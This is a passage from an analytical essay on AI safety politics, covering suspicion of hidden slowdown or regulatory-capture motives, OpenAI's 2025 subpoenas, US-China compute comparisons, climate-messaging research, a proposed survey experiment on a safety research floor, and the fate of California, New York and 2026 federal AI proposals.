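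The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng teaches AI and invests in companies that use it, so he has an interest in fast progress. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. He cites a large British study in which warnings about job losses and harm to children moved people to act, but warnings about extinction largely did not. He expects campaigners to switch to whichever concern works. He also criticises state laws that limit AI development and suspects large AI companies of exaggerating danger to block free competing models.

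Some advocates do recommend switching from extinction to more immediate concerns. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that campaigns built around extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an advocate's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar case. Its author still considers catastrophic risk important and praises ControlAI for using it to win over more than a hundred parliamentarians, but thinks it is the wrong way to build public pressure and that campaigners should meet people "where they are".

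A campaigner who worries about both children and extinction can follow this advice honestly. Following it is misleading if the campaigner cares mainly about extinction, wants a pause, and lets the audience believe that protecting children is the whole purpose. The advocates published their advice openly on the Effective Altruism Forum, but someone who sees an advertisement about children is unlikely to have read it there.

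More recent tests suggest how the two kinds of message can work together. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women and recorded their reactions. The firm's report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moving on to the Hugging Face hack and then the danger of catastrophe, and ending with proposals for government action. The researchers had expected that they would need to build credibility with present-day concerns before introducing the larger risks. Engagious doesn't say who paid for the research.

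Ng could fairly call this a script for turning one kind of worry into another, but it mentions catastrophe openly, and none of the six policies it promotes is a pause or a spending floor. The policies include government testing, incident reports, an emergency off switch and tighter controls on chip exports. In the first round of tests, people supported all six whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners could therefore have left catastrophe out and still won support, but they spent the second round making that part of the script more convincing.

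Campaigners also pay other people to deliver their messages. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ControlAI's own YouTube videos received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator received 1.6 million. Viewers should know who is paying, but ControlAI is open about what it wants, so its sponsorship isn't evidence of a hidden goal.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

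In 2025 OpenAI used the courts to find out who was behind some of its critics. As part of its legal battle with Elon Musk, it issued subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents. At least seven nonprofits received them, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit* reports that the company wanted information about donors and every communication that mentioned Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg. In this case, the suspected hidden beneficiaries were OpenAI's competitors.

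Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the dispute and that OpenAI wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks.

Nathan Calvin of Encode gave a different account, which Mowshowitz published in *OpenAI #15*. As he and his wife sat down to dinner, a sheriff's deputy came to their door with a request from OpenAI for all his private communications about SB 53, which Encode supported. That request is hard to explain as a search for Musk's money, and it supports the nonprofits' complaint of intimidation. Several of the groups, including Encode and the Midas Project, denied receiving money from Musk. Six of the seven had no part in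 the lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief.

A subpoena is evidence of what OpenAI suspected, but it doesn't prove that the suspicion was correct. OpenAI was also a poor judge, because it was in a lawsuit with Musk and the nonprofits were criticising its plans to restructure. It later endorsed the employees' letter that Encode had helped organise, although its president had been funding the super PAC that fights AI regulation. OpenAI's leaders were on both sides of the argument in these years, whereas Sacks thinks the company wants regulation to protect its position.

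### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Some opponents also suspect that safety proposals would help rival countries. The Washington Free Beacon's editors argue that Amodei's call for cooperation with China would mean giving up America's edge in AI. This objection doesn't require anyone to have a hidden motive, because even a sincere slowdown could benefit a rival that ignored it. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups likewise objected that US regulation wouldn't bind China. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, so they feared the US slowing down alone.

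Interest groups have also encouraged the fear of an AI arms race with China. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign against the super PAC Leading the Future, accuses the PAC of paying TikTok influencers to spread alarm about such a race. QuitGPT is a hostile source, and paid promotion doesn't make the concern false.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the US can give up some of its research lead, which is only a few months, because its lead in compute is about nine to one, or several years. He assumes from the start that pacing would make AI safer, and he writes for Forethought, a research organisation where William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, has worked. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a similar argument from a tenfold compute advantage.

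Suppose China has one unit of compute and the US has nine. If China uses half a unit for research and the US matches it, the US has 8.5 units left to run AI systems, 17 times China's 0.5. Parrack says this could mean far more AI workers in the economy and the military. If three American companies each matched China's research separately, the ratio would still be 15 to 1.

Parrack also compares individual companies. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, and he estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. Speed rises less than compute because researchers can't do everything in parallel. His figures are consistent with research speed rising with the square root of compute.

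The same rule gives a rough estimate of a safety research floor's effect. Suppose the American lab met a 25% floor by cutting its capabilities research by a third, as Dean and Larsen's imaginary company would have to. If both labs otherwise divided their compute the same way, the American lab's advantage in research compute would fall from 3.5 times to about 2.3 times, and its research would still be about 1.5 times as fast as its rival's. If it also had to reserve 70% of its compute for customers, its research would be only about half as fast as its rival's.

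A four-month delay might use up most of an American company's lead, which the company would then have to rebuild with faster research. Parrack replies that a steadier pace may avoid setbacks like the failed training runs, forced pauses and cancelled release that delayed OpenAI by weeks or months in 2026. He also argues that China could already erase the lead by stealing American models, and that slowing down would give companies time to improve their security.

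However, national totals could be misleading. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the important question is whether China can concentrate enough compute in one lab. If five American companies shared the nine units equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project that used all of China's compute. A strict floor could remove much of that advantage. CSIS judged that China had enough chips to match training runs of about 100,000 chips, but expected a single frontier model to need millions by 2030, which would be much harder for China to supply.

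Some Chinese commentary is just as suspicious of American motives. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, ran an interview with Sacks under a headline describing the AI giants' calls to slow down as a way of bargaining with the US government. It relayed his view that Anthropic and OpenAI form a duopoly and use safety to ask for legal favours. Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, a post for the newsletter China Tech Bite, argues that American companies and investors are competing for the power to define "safety" and write the industry's rules, and that the debate has never really been about speed. In this account, the public has no part in the negotiations.

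Neither outlet speaks for the Chinese government, but a Chinese official who agreed with them would have little reason to slow down in return. He would expect the American companies to speed up again once they had the rules they wanted, and many Americans expect much the same of China.

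## Does suspicion of motives reduce support for safety measures?

Whether suspicion reduces support depends on whose motives people suspect. Americans who distrust AI companies are more willing to slow AI down, while Europeans who distrust politicians are less willing to accept climate policies with obvious costs. No known study has tested how suspicion affects support for a safety research floor, so most of the evidence comes from other subjects, especially climate change.

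Suspicion could reduce support for safety measures in two ways. People may discount a message when they think the speaker has an unstated aim, and they may doubt that a problem exists when they dislike the proposed remedy. For example, an accelerationist might decide that a floor's backers really want a pause, or that AI can't be very dangerous if the proposed answer is to slow it down.

### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

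Campbell and Kay (2014) named the second reaction in *Solution Aversion*. In their climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, then evaluated either a government regulation, such as a carbon tax, or a free-market policy, such as innovation in green technology. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that only 22% of Republicans who saw the regulation believed temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% of those who saw the free-market policy. The policy made no difference to what Democrats believed.

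Liberals reacted similarly to a remedy they disliked. When the proposed answer to violent home break-ins was looser gun laws, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen.

These experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. If 150 people took part in the climate experiment and half were Republicans, each Republican group would have had fewer than 40 people, and the 33-point gap would have a margin of error of about 20 points. The effect may be real but much smaller than 33 points.

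Larger experiments on climate messages have produced much smaller effects. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages changed several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects varied little between parties. None of the messages led people to give more money to environmental causes. The team, which included Campbell, measured different outcomes from those in the 2014 experiment, but a 33-point effect from a short text would be extraordinary compared with these results.

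Campbell and Kay's result may also reflect suspicion of the messenger rather than dislike of the remedy. A Republican who sees a forecast next to a carbon tax may conclude that an environmental campaigner wrote both, and trust the forecast less for that reason. The experiment can't easily separate the two explanations.

Many people reject a remedy without denying the problem. Umeå University's *Political distrust a major barrier to climate action* describes surveys in 23 European countries in which three-quarters of people believed in climate change and its dangers, but only about a third supported higher taxes on fossil fuels. At least four in ten therefore accepted the problem without supporting the tax.

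If solution aversion affects views of AI, it gives campaigners who want a slowdown a reason to hide that aim. They could expect more people to believe in the danger if the proposed remedy is research funding and nobody mentions a pause. This works only as long as the audience doesn't find out that they want a slowdown.

### Do advocates lose credibility?

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether scientists lose credibility when they advocate a policy. In the summer of 2014 they showed more than 1,200 American adults a biography and a single Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), a summary from the journal's publisher, lists six versions of the post:

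- a recent scientific finding
- the risks and impacts of climate change
- the pros and cons of several policies
- a general call for action
- a call to limit carbon dioxide from coal power plants
- a call to build more nuclear power plants

Only the call for nuclear power damaged Wilson's credibility, and Eos, an earth science magazine, reports that the damage was slight. Asking for limits on coal plants did not damage his credibility, even though it meant more regulation. One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation that conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything.

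Judging by this experiment, people seem to object to particular policies more than to advocacy itself. But Wilson was open about what he wanted, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to someone who hides their aims. In that respect, he is more like Bengio and Hinton than like the tactical campaigners Leahy and Alfour described.

In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) asked people directly about Wilson's motives. They showed 2,453 American adults a newspaper article in which he discussed flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In some versions he only gave information. In others he also proposed an uncontroversial law, such as signs about hand washing, or a controversial one, such as compulsory yearly flu shots.

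The researchers later found errors in their data and published new figures in *Correction* (2019). Endorsing compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale. Endorsing the other three controversial laws did not clearly lower it, and endorsing the one on severe weather raised it by 0.26 points.

Readers of the flu-shot article were less inclined to think that Wilson wanted to inform or serve the public, and more inclined to think his politics had motivated him. Changes in perceived motives account for about half of his lost credibility (0.20 of the 0.38 points), mostly because of doubts about whether he wanted to serve the public. Believing that he was acting on his politics made almost no difference by itself, and people who thought he was trying to persuade them found him slightly more credible.

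If the same is true of AI, an accusation of regulatory capture may be more damaging than one of seeking a backdoor pause, because a campaigner who secretly wants to slow a dangerous technology might still be serving the public, while a company that wants rules to hurt its rivals isn't. This is speculative, partly because Beall and colleagues randomly assigned the articles but not readers' views of Wilson's motives. A reader who hated compulsory vaccination may have disliked Wilson for that reason and then rated both his motives and his credibility lower.

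### When the message doesn't match the motive

Rabinovich, Morton and Birney came closer to testing how people react to a hidden aim in *Communicating climate science*. In their first experiment, people trusted climate scientists more if the researchers had led them to believe that scientists aim to inform the public rather than persuade it. Their second experiment also varied the message. As Beall and colleagues describe it, a persuasive message increased trust among people who expected persuasion and reduced it among people who expected information.

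People lost trust because what they got didn't match what they expected. By the same logic, a campaigner who openly wants to slow AI could argue for a slowdown without losing much trust, while one who claimed only to want more research would lose trust by making the same argument.

Companies can also attract suspicion when they spend money on a good cause. In *Sustainability or profitability?*, de Vries and colleagues (2015) told people about a fictional oil company that was investing in carbon capture technology, either to help the environment or to make a profit, according to the company. In all three experiments, people suspected more greenwashing, or false environmental virtue, when the company gave the environmental reason. An AI company might conclude that it should present safety research as good business, which is roughly how Zuckerberg presents it.

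The result did not replicate in a larger test. The three original experiments had only 157 usable participants in total. Løhre, Høstaker and Hoprekstad (2024), in *Profit Motives, Environmental Motives, and Perceived Corporate Greenwashing Revisited*, repeated one of them with 516 people and added a construction company and a mixed motive. The original gap was 0.98 standard deviations, which is very large. The new gap was 0.09 in the opposite direction, and its margin of error included zero but no value close to the original figure. People also had a better opinion of companies that gave an environmental or mixed motive than of those that mentioned only profit.

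On this evidence, a developer risks little by saying that it funds safety research for the public's sake. The comparison is also useful because it changed only the stated reason for the investment, as a test of a safety research floor would need to do.

### Distrust matters most when people can see the cost

Fairbrother, Johansson Sevä and Kulin (2025), in *How do Europeans want to fight climate change?*, surveyed 6,119 people in Sweden, Spain, Germany and Poland in mid-2021. They asked about 16 climate policies and measured trust in politicians with nine questions, such as whether politicians tell the truth and do their jobs well. On whether politicians tell the truth, the most common answer was "Not at all". For most of the policies, they randomly varied whether the description mentioned a particular cost.

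Support was about a third of a point lower on a seven-point scale for versions with a higher or more obvious cost. The drop was larger among people who distrusted politicians. People with high trust supported the costly versions almost as much as the other versions, and trust made little difference to support when the description mentioned no cost.

This helps explain why carbon taxes are so unpopular, even though many economists consider them the cheapest way to cut emissions. The cost of a tax is obvious, and people who distrust politicians don't expect to get much in return. Support for a fossil fuel tax rose when people were told that savings elsewhere would offset it. Fuel efficiency standards can also raise prices, but people are less likely to notice, and these standards were among the most popular policies.

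A safety research floor is more like an efficiency standard than a tax, since companies would pay for it and voters wouldn't get a bill. So it might be quite popular until an opponent pointed out a drawback, such as a four-month delay in better AI or a smaller lead over China. People who distrust politicians would probably be the first to stop supporting it. But Fairbrother and colleagues measured general distrust, not whether people suspected a hidden aim behind any of the policies.

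Uppsala University's *Trust more important than cost in climate policy* (2025) reports the researchers' advice that governments make more use of policies with less visible costs and also be honest about what policies cost. It may be hard to do both, since honesty will make a policy less popular if people support it because they haven't noticed the cost.

### Do AI researchers prefer safety research to slower progress?

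Backers of a floor who admit that they want to slow AI will lose support if their audience likes safety research but dislikes a slowdown. Many AI researchers seem to hold both views.

In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Grace and colleagues published in 2024, respondents broadly agreed that work on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority, but they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the survey's respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They answered well before the events that led employees to publish their open letter in July 2026, so the survey is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

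A smaller and slightly newer survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), shows a similar division. Among the 111 AI experts surveyed, most of them academics, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time".

Field also asked when people should build artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI better than the best human scientists at science and engineering research, with options ranging from never to as fast as possible. Safety researchers mostly chose "Eventually, but not soon", people in industry were more divided, and there was little consensus across the whole sample. The experts therefore agreed much more on safety work than on how fast AI should advance.

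The 17% figure probably understates how many experts think safety work slows AI, because the statement combined this claim with the claim that safety work wastes time. Someone who was glad of the slowdown would have disagreed with the second claim. Only one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and he recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship programme.

Some experts in each survey would presumably support a floor as an investment but not as a form of pacing. They would be the most likely to feel cheated if they later learned that a backer wanted to slow AI.

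### What does the public want?

American adults leaned towards slowing AI in a 2023 survey. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 1,099 of them on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Average agreement with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" was 4.90. The average was 4.66 for a ban on developing AI that is smarter than humans, and 4.64 for a global ban on data centres large enough to train it. These averages are only moderately above the midpoint of 4, but they suggest that a backer of a safety research floor wouldn't necessarily lose public support by calling it a way to slow AI.

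People who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing AI. Among people with similar trust in government and in AI technology, Bullock and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in trust in companies was associated with a decrease of 0.27 standard deviations in support for slowing AI. The decrease was 0.14 after they also controlled for how dangerous people thought AI was. Suspicion of a developer's motives can therefore increase support for a safety measure, since people who think companies put profit first have a reason to want rules for them.

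Trust in government appeared to have the opposite effect. Among people with the same levels of trust in AI companies and in AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in trust in government went with a rise of 0.23 in support for slowing AI. People who trusted the government also tended to trust AI companies, and without this adjustment, those who trusted the government more were less supportive of a slowdown.

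More recent evidence covers regulation in general. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

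Participants were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance. People with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than everyone else. Most people who write laws and run companies belong to that group, so they may be harder to persuade than the public.

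Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology companies and agreement that AI needs regulation. This differs from the result for slowing AI, possibly because people who trust the companies accept rules that don't hold them back. If so, a research floor seen as an investment would appeal both to people who trust the companies and to people who don't, while one seen as a way to slow AI would lose some support among those who do. But the two surveys were more than two years apart and covered different countries, which could also explain the difference.

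Political ideology had little to do with support for regulation in this American survey. Conservatives were somewhat more supportive than liberals of bans on advanced AI, and the two groups did not differ on slowing it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a study of attitudes to EU rules, similarly found that support depended mainly on whether people thought existing regulation was adequate.

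Poll questions about AI risk that don't mention a policy are a poor guide to support for that policy. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement the following year. Both supporters and opponents of a pause could agree with it, so the answers don't show whether people wanted to pay for safety research or accept slower progress.

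### An experiment on the floor itself

Researchers have tested how the framing of AI affects support for regulation. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Heinrich and Witko, who found that emphasising the threat to jobs increased support among people who knew more about technology. The Engagious groups responded to different warnings about AI. But no known experiment has described the same safety research floor to every participant and varied only the sponsor's stated reason for it.

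Such an experiment could begin with a fictional sponsor that proposes a floor of 25% of all compute. All participants would read the same rule and the same estimate that it would delay more capable AI by about four months. Without that estimate, participants who read that the sponsor wanted to slow AI might assume a longer delay, and the researchers couldn't tell whether those participants disliked the motive or the delay.

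The researchers would randomly divide participants into three groups. Everyone would give a first opinion, read a leaked message from the sponsor, and answer the questions again.

| Group | Public reason for the floor | Reason in the leaked message |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Companies spend too little on safety research | Companies spend too little on safety research |
| Pacing | AI needs to slow down so that safety research can catch up | AI needs to slow down so that safety research can catch up |
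| Investment, later revealed as pacing | Companies spend too little on safety research | AI needs to slow down so that safety research can catch up |

The first round of answers would show whether a sponsor who wanted to slow AI would lose support by saying so. If so, the pacing group would support the floor less than the other two groups. The second round would measure how much support the sponsor would lose by hiding that aim and being found out. By then the pacing group and the third group would know the same things about the floor and its purpose, but only the third would have reason to feel deceived. If both groups had equally low support, people would be objecting to the slowdown rather than the concealment.

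The questions should cover more than the floor. Asking how dangerous AI is would test for solution aversion, because people who dislike a slowdown should rate the danger lower once they learn that the sponsor wants one. Asking about a different sponsor's measure, such as compulsory incident reports, would show whether one group's deception damages the rest of the safety movement. Participants should also state at the start whether they want AI to advance faster or slower, because the leak might put off accelerationists and please people who want a pause, and an average across everyone could hide both reactions.

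A reliable experiment would need many more people than most of the studies of motives have used. If about half of participants support the floor, the usual calculation gives roughly 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points. Detecting a 4-point difference with the same probability takes about 2,450 per group, or more than 7,000 across three groups.

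The people who decide whether to adopt a floor may also react differently from the public. Legislative aides and company executives already know many of the groups involved and have heard the accusations. Researchers could run the same experiment on aides, but with 100 in each group they could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points.

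## How has suspicion affected AI safety proposals put to governments?

Suspicion of a hidden slowdown seems to have affected the fate of AI safety proposals less than their cost to companies and who held power. In California, the governor vetoed one safety bill and signed a milder one from the same senator a year later. In Washington, President Trump called fears about AI a hoax and about two weeks later signed a voluntary safety accord with the heads of leading AI companies.

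None of these proposals included a safety research floor, so they are only indirect evidence of how governments would treat one. They do allow a rough test of whether suspicion of a hidden slowdown is the main obstacle. If it is, we would expect people who openly ask for a slowdown to do better than people who don't, and governments to reject any proposal from backers they distrust. If cost, lobbying, party control and recent incidents matter more, we would expect those same backers to succeed when they ask for less.

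| Proposal | What it required | What critics called it | How policymakers described it | Outcome | Other likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Safety tests, safeguards and an off switch for the costliest models, with liability for harm | An innovation killer | Well-intentioned, but aimed at the wrong models (Governor Newsom) | Vetoed | Lobbying, legal liability |
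| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | One more state law for companies to juggle | A balance between safety and growth (Newsom) | Signed | Milder terms, advice from the governor's own experts |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Safety plans and incident reports | A brake on American progress | A standard in line with California's (Governor Hochul) | Signed after amendments | Lower fines, SB 53 as a model |
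| Company heads' call to slow down (September 2026) | Slower development, outside evaluators, an antitrust waiver | A bid for regulatory capture | Alarm over a hoax (Trump) | Rejected | Competition with China, existing policy |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | Internal controls, checks on those controls, outside audits and board oversight, all voluntary | Only a start (Amodei, who signed it) | A "constitution" for an industry that polices itself (Trump) | Signed | Recent incidents, low cost |
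| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | A ban on today's AI | An answer to a national emergency (Senator Sanders) | Not passed | Republican control of Congress, very broad terms |

### One senator, two bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both California bills. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to put safeguards in place and test whether their models could cause critical harm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn the models off. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public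 safety.

California's AI safety bill didn't tell companies how much to spend on safety research or how fast to train, but opponents still attacked it as a slowdown. The technology industry called it an innovation killer and lobbied intensely against it, according to Brice's *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024). Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

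One part of SB 1047 counts against the suspicion that its backers secretly wanted to stop AI. The bill would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster to give researchers and startups cheap access to compute. This may have been meant to win over the industry, but a campaigner trying to deprive AI of resources would hardly want the state to buy more chips.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) called the bill well-intentioned, agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and didn't accuse anyone of wanting a pause. His main complaint was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large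 model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Wiener replied that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also complained that the governor's office hadn't raised these points while the text could still be changed. Newsom's two criticisms can both be true, since a rule may be too strict for the models it covers and useless for the rest. But the complaint about timing is fair if Newsom really wanted a better version of the same bill.

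A veto message is a public justification, so if Newsom privately suspected a senator from his own party of wanting to stop AI, he would have had good reasons to leave that out. He did mention near the top of the message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which would give a governor reason to listen to them.

The law that followed is better evidence than Newsom's veto message. After the veto, a group of experts convened by Newsom recommended greater transparency, and Wiener drew on their report for SB 53. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It has no equivalent of SB 1047's off switch or its liability for catastrophic harm.

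Several of the same people backed both bills. Encode, the advocacy group that later helped organise the employees' letter, supported both. Nathan Calvin, who received OpenAI's subpoena at his home, spoke for one of SB 1047's sponsors in 2024 and for Encode a year later. Anyone who distrusted these people in 2024 had just as much reason to distrust them in 2025, yet the second bill became law. The main differences were that it required much less of companies and that the governor helped shape it.

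Suspicion could still have influenced the content of SB 53. Wiener may have dropped the off switch partly because it made the earlier bill look like a way to stop AI. But the off switch and the liability were also among the provisions companies had most reason to oppose because of their cost, so comparing the two bills can't show how much each motive contributed to their removal.

Newsom's reasoning would be a problem for a safety research floor even if he trusted everyone who proposed it. He wanted rules that follow a system's risk, and he questioned thresholds based on a model's cost and computation. A 25% floor would require the same share from a company with dangerous models as from one with harmless models. His worry about a false sense of security resembles what Campos said about responsible scaling policies, although Campos wanted much stricter rules.

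### The campaign against Alex Bores

New York's RAISE Act, which set safety requirements for frontier developers, became law despite opposition, but in a weaker form. Alex Bores, a state assembly member who used to work in the technology industry, co-wrote the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million.

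A month earlier, Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposes AI regulation, had named Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. Its leaders said that state laws like the RAISE Act would slow American progress and help China win the AI race. The Act does not address research budgets or compute. Like SB 1047, it left spending alone, but opponents still said it would slow AI. The backers of a floor should therefore expect the same charge even if they find a design that causes no delay.

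Alex Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 by 35.0% to 39.1%, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores ends in a draw*. Leading the Future spent $8.15 million on the race, and groups with ties to Anthropic spent $19.26 million supporting him.

Bores's defeat does not clearly show that the super PAC Leading the Future punished him for regulating AI, or that other politicians will be deterred. His side spent more than twice as much as the other and lost, which is hard to explain by money alone. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and was the retiring congressman Jerry Nadler's chosen successor (NOTUS, *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*). Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) adds that Bores became nationally known because Leading the Future had made him its top target. He might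 have done worse without its attacks.

The campaign also didn't stop the RAISE Act, which became law a month after Leading the Future named its target. But it could still discourage the next bill. In his concession speech, Bores said that some of the most powerful people on the planet had wanted to make an example of him. Gizmodo (2026) reports his earlier claim that Democratic leaders were telling candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI. Bores had an interest in saying so, but if he was right, the most important effect of such campaigns is to deter people from making proposals, and a comparison of bills that reached a governor's desk would miss that effect.

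Other races give politicians less reason to be afraid. By late June, AI super PACs had spent more than $50 million on 35 elections. According to Fortune (2026), nearly $28 million came from groups that favour safety rules and $22 million from groups that favour fewer limits on industry, and AI companies got very little in return. Neither side can therefore count on its money to win elections.

### What happened when company heads asked openly

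In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies publicly said that AI should slow down. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei also asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Altman and Musk agreed the same day. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the supporters.

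They were open about wanting a slowdown, which Amodei had put in his title. If concealment were the reason governments refuse such requests, this one should have met less resistance than most.

Trump rejected the proposal within a day. He told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were warning of things that wouldn't happen, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said on television that there shouldn't be a moratorium because China would overtake the United States (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). Johnson wanted the companies to take the lead in making AI safer.

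On Monday Trump went much further, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and alleging a conspiracy against AI and data centres that pleased only China, according to posts quoted in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Vice-President JD Vance backed him, while Democrats called on Congress to act.

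Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The question is reasonable, but it contradicts the accusation of regulatory capture that his adviser David Sacks made the same weekend. Both men were suspicious of the companies, but Sacks thought they wanted rules because they would profit from them, while Trump found the request strange because the rules would ruin them.

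Trump plainly suspected a plot, but he would probably have refused the request even if he had believed Amodei's essay was entirely sincere. His policy long predated his suspicion of this request. He revoked the Biden administration's directive on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025, and six months later his administration published a plan for faster innovation with less federal scrutiny. Garekar also describes a June 2026 order that let companies decide whether the government should review their new models. Trump also had reasons that didn't depend on anyone's motives, chiefly China and the economy. KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*, a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

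His administration was also willing to restrict AI when it saw a specific danger. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change of approach. In June the government banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export control law because no AI safety law gave it the power.

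A government that rejects slowing AI blocked two of the most advanced models for two weeks, which is more than any safety research floor would do. The administration had been quarrelling with Anthropic since the previous winter, and it may have found Anthropic's models easier to block than another company's. Still, the episode suggests that officials respond more readily to a specific weakness in one model than to a general argument for slower progress.

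### The accord that followed

On 29 September, fifteen days after the posts about a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

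- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this work.

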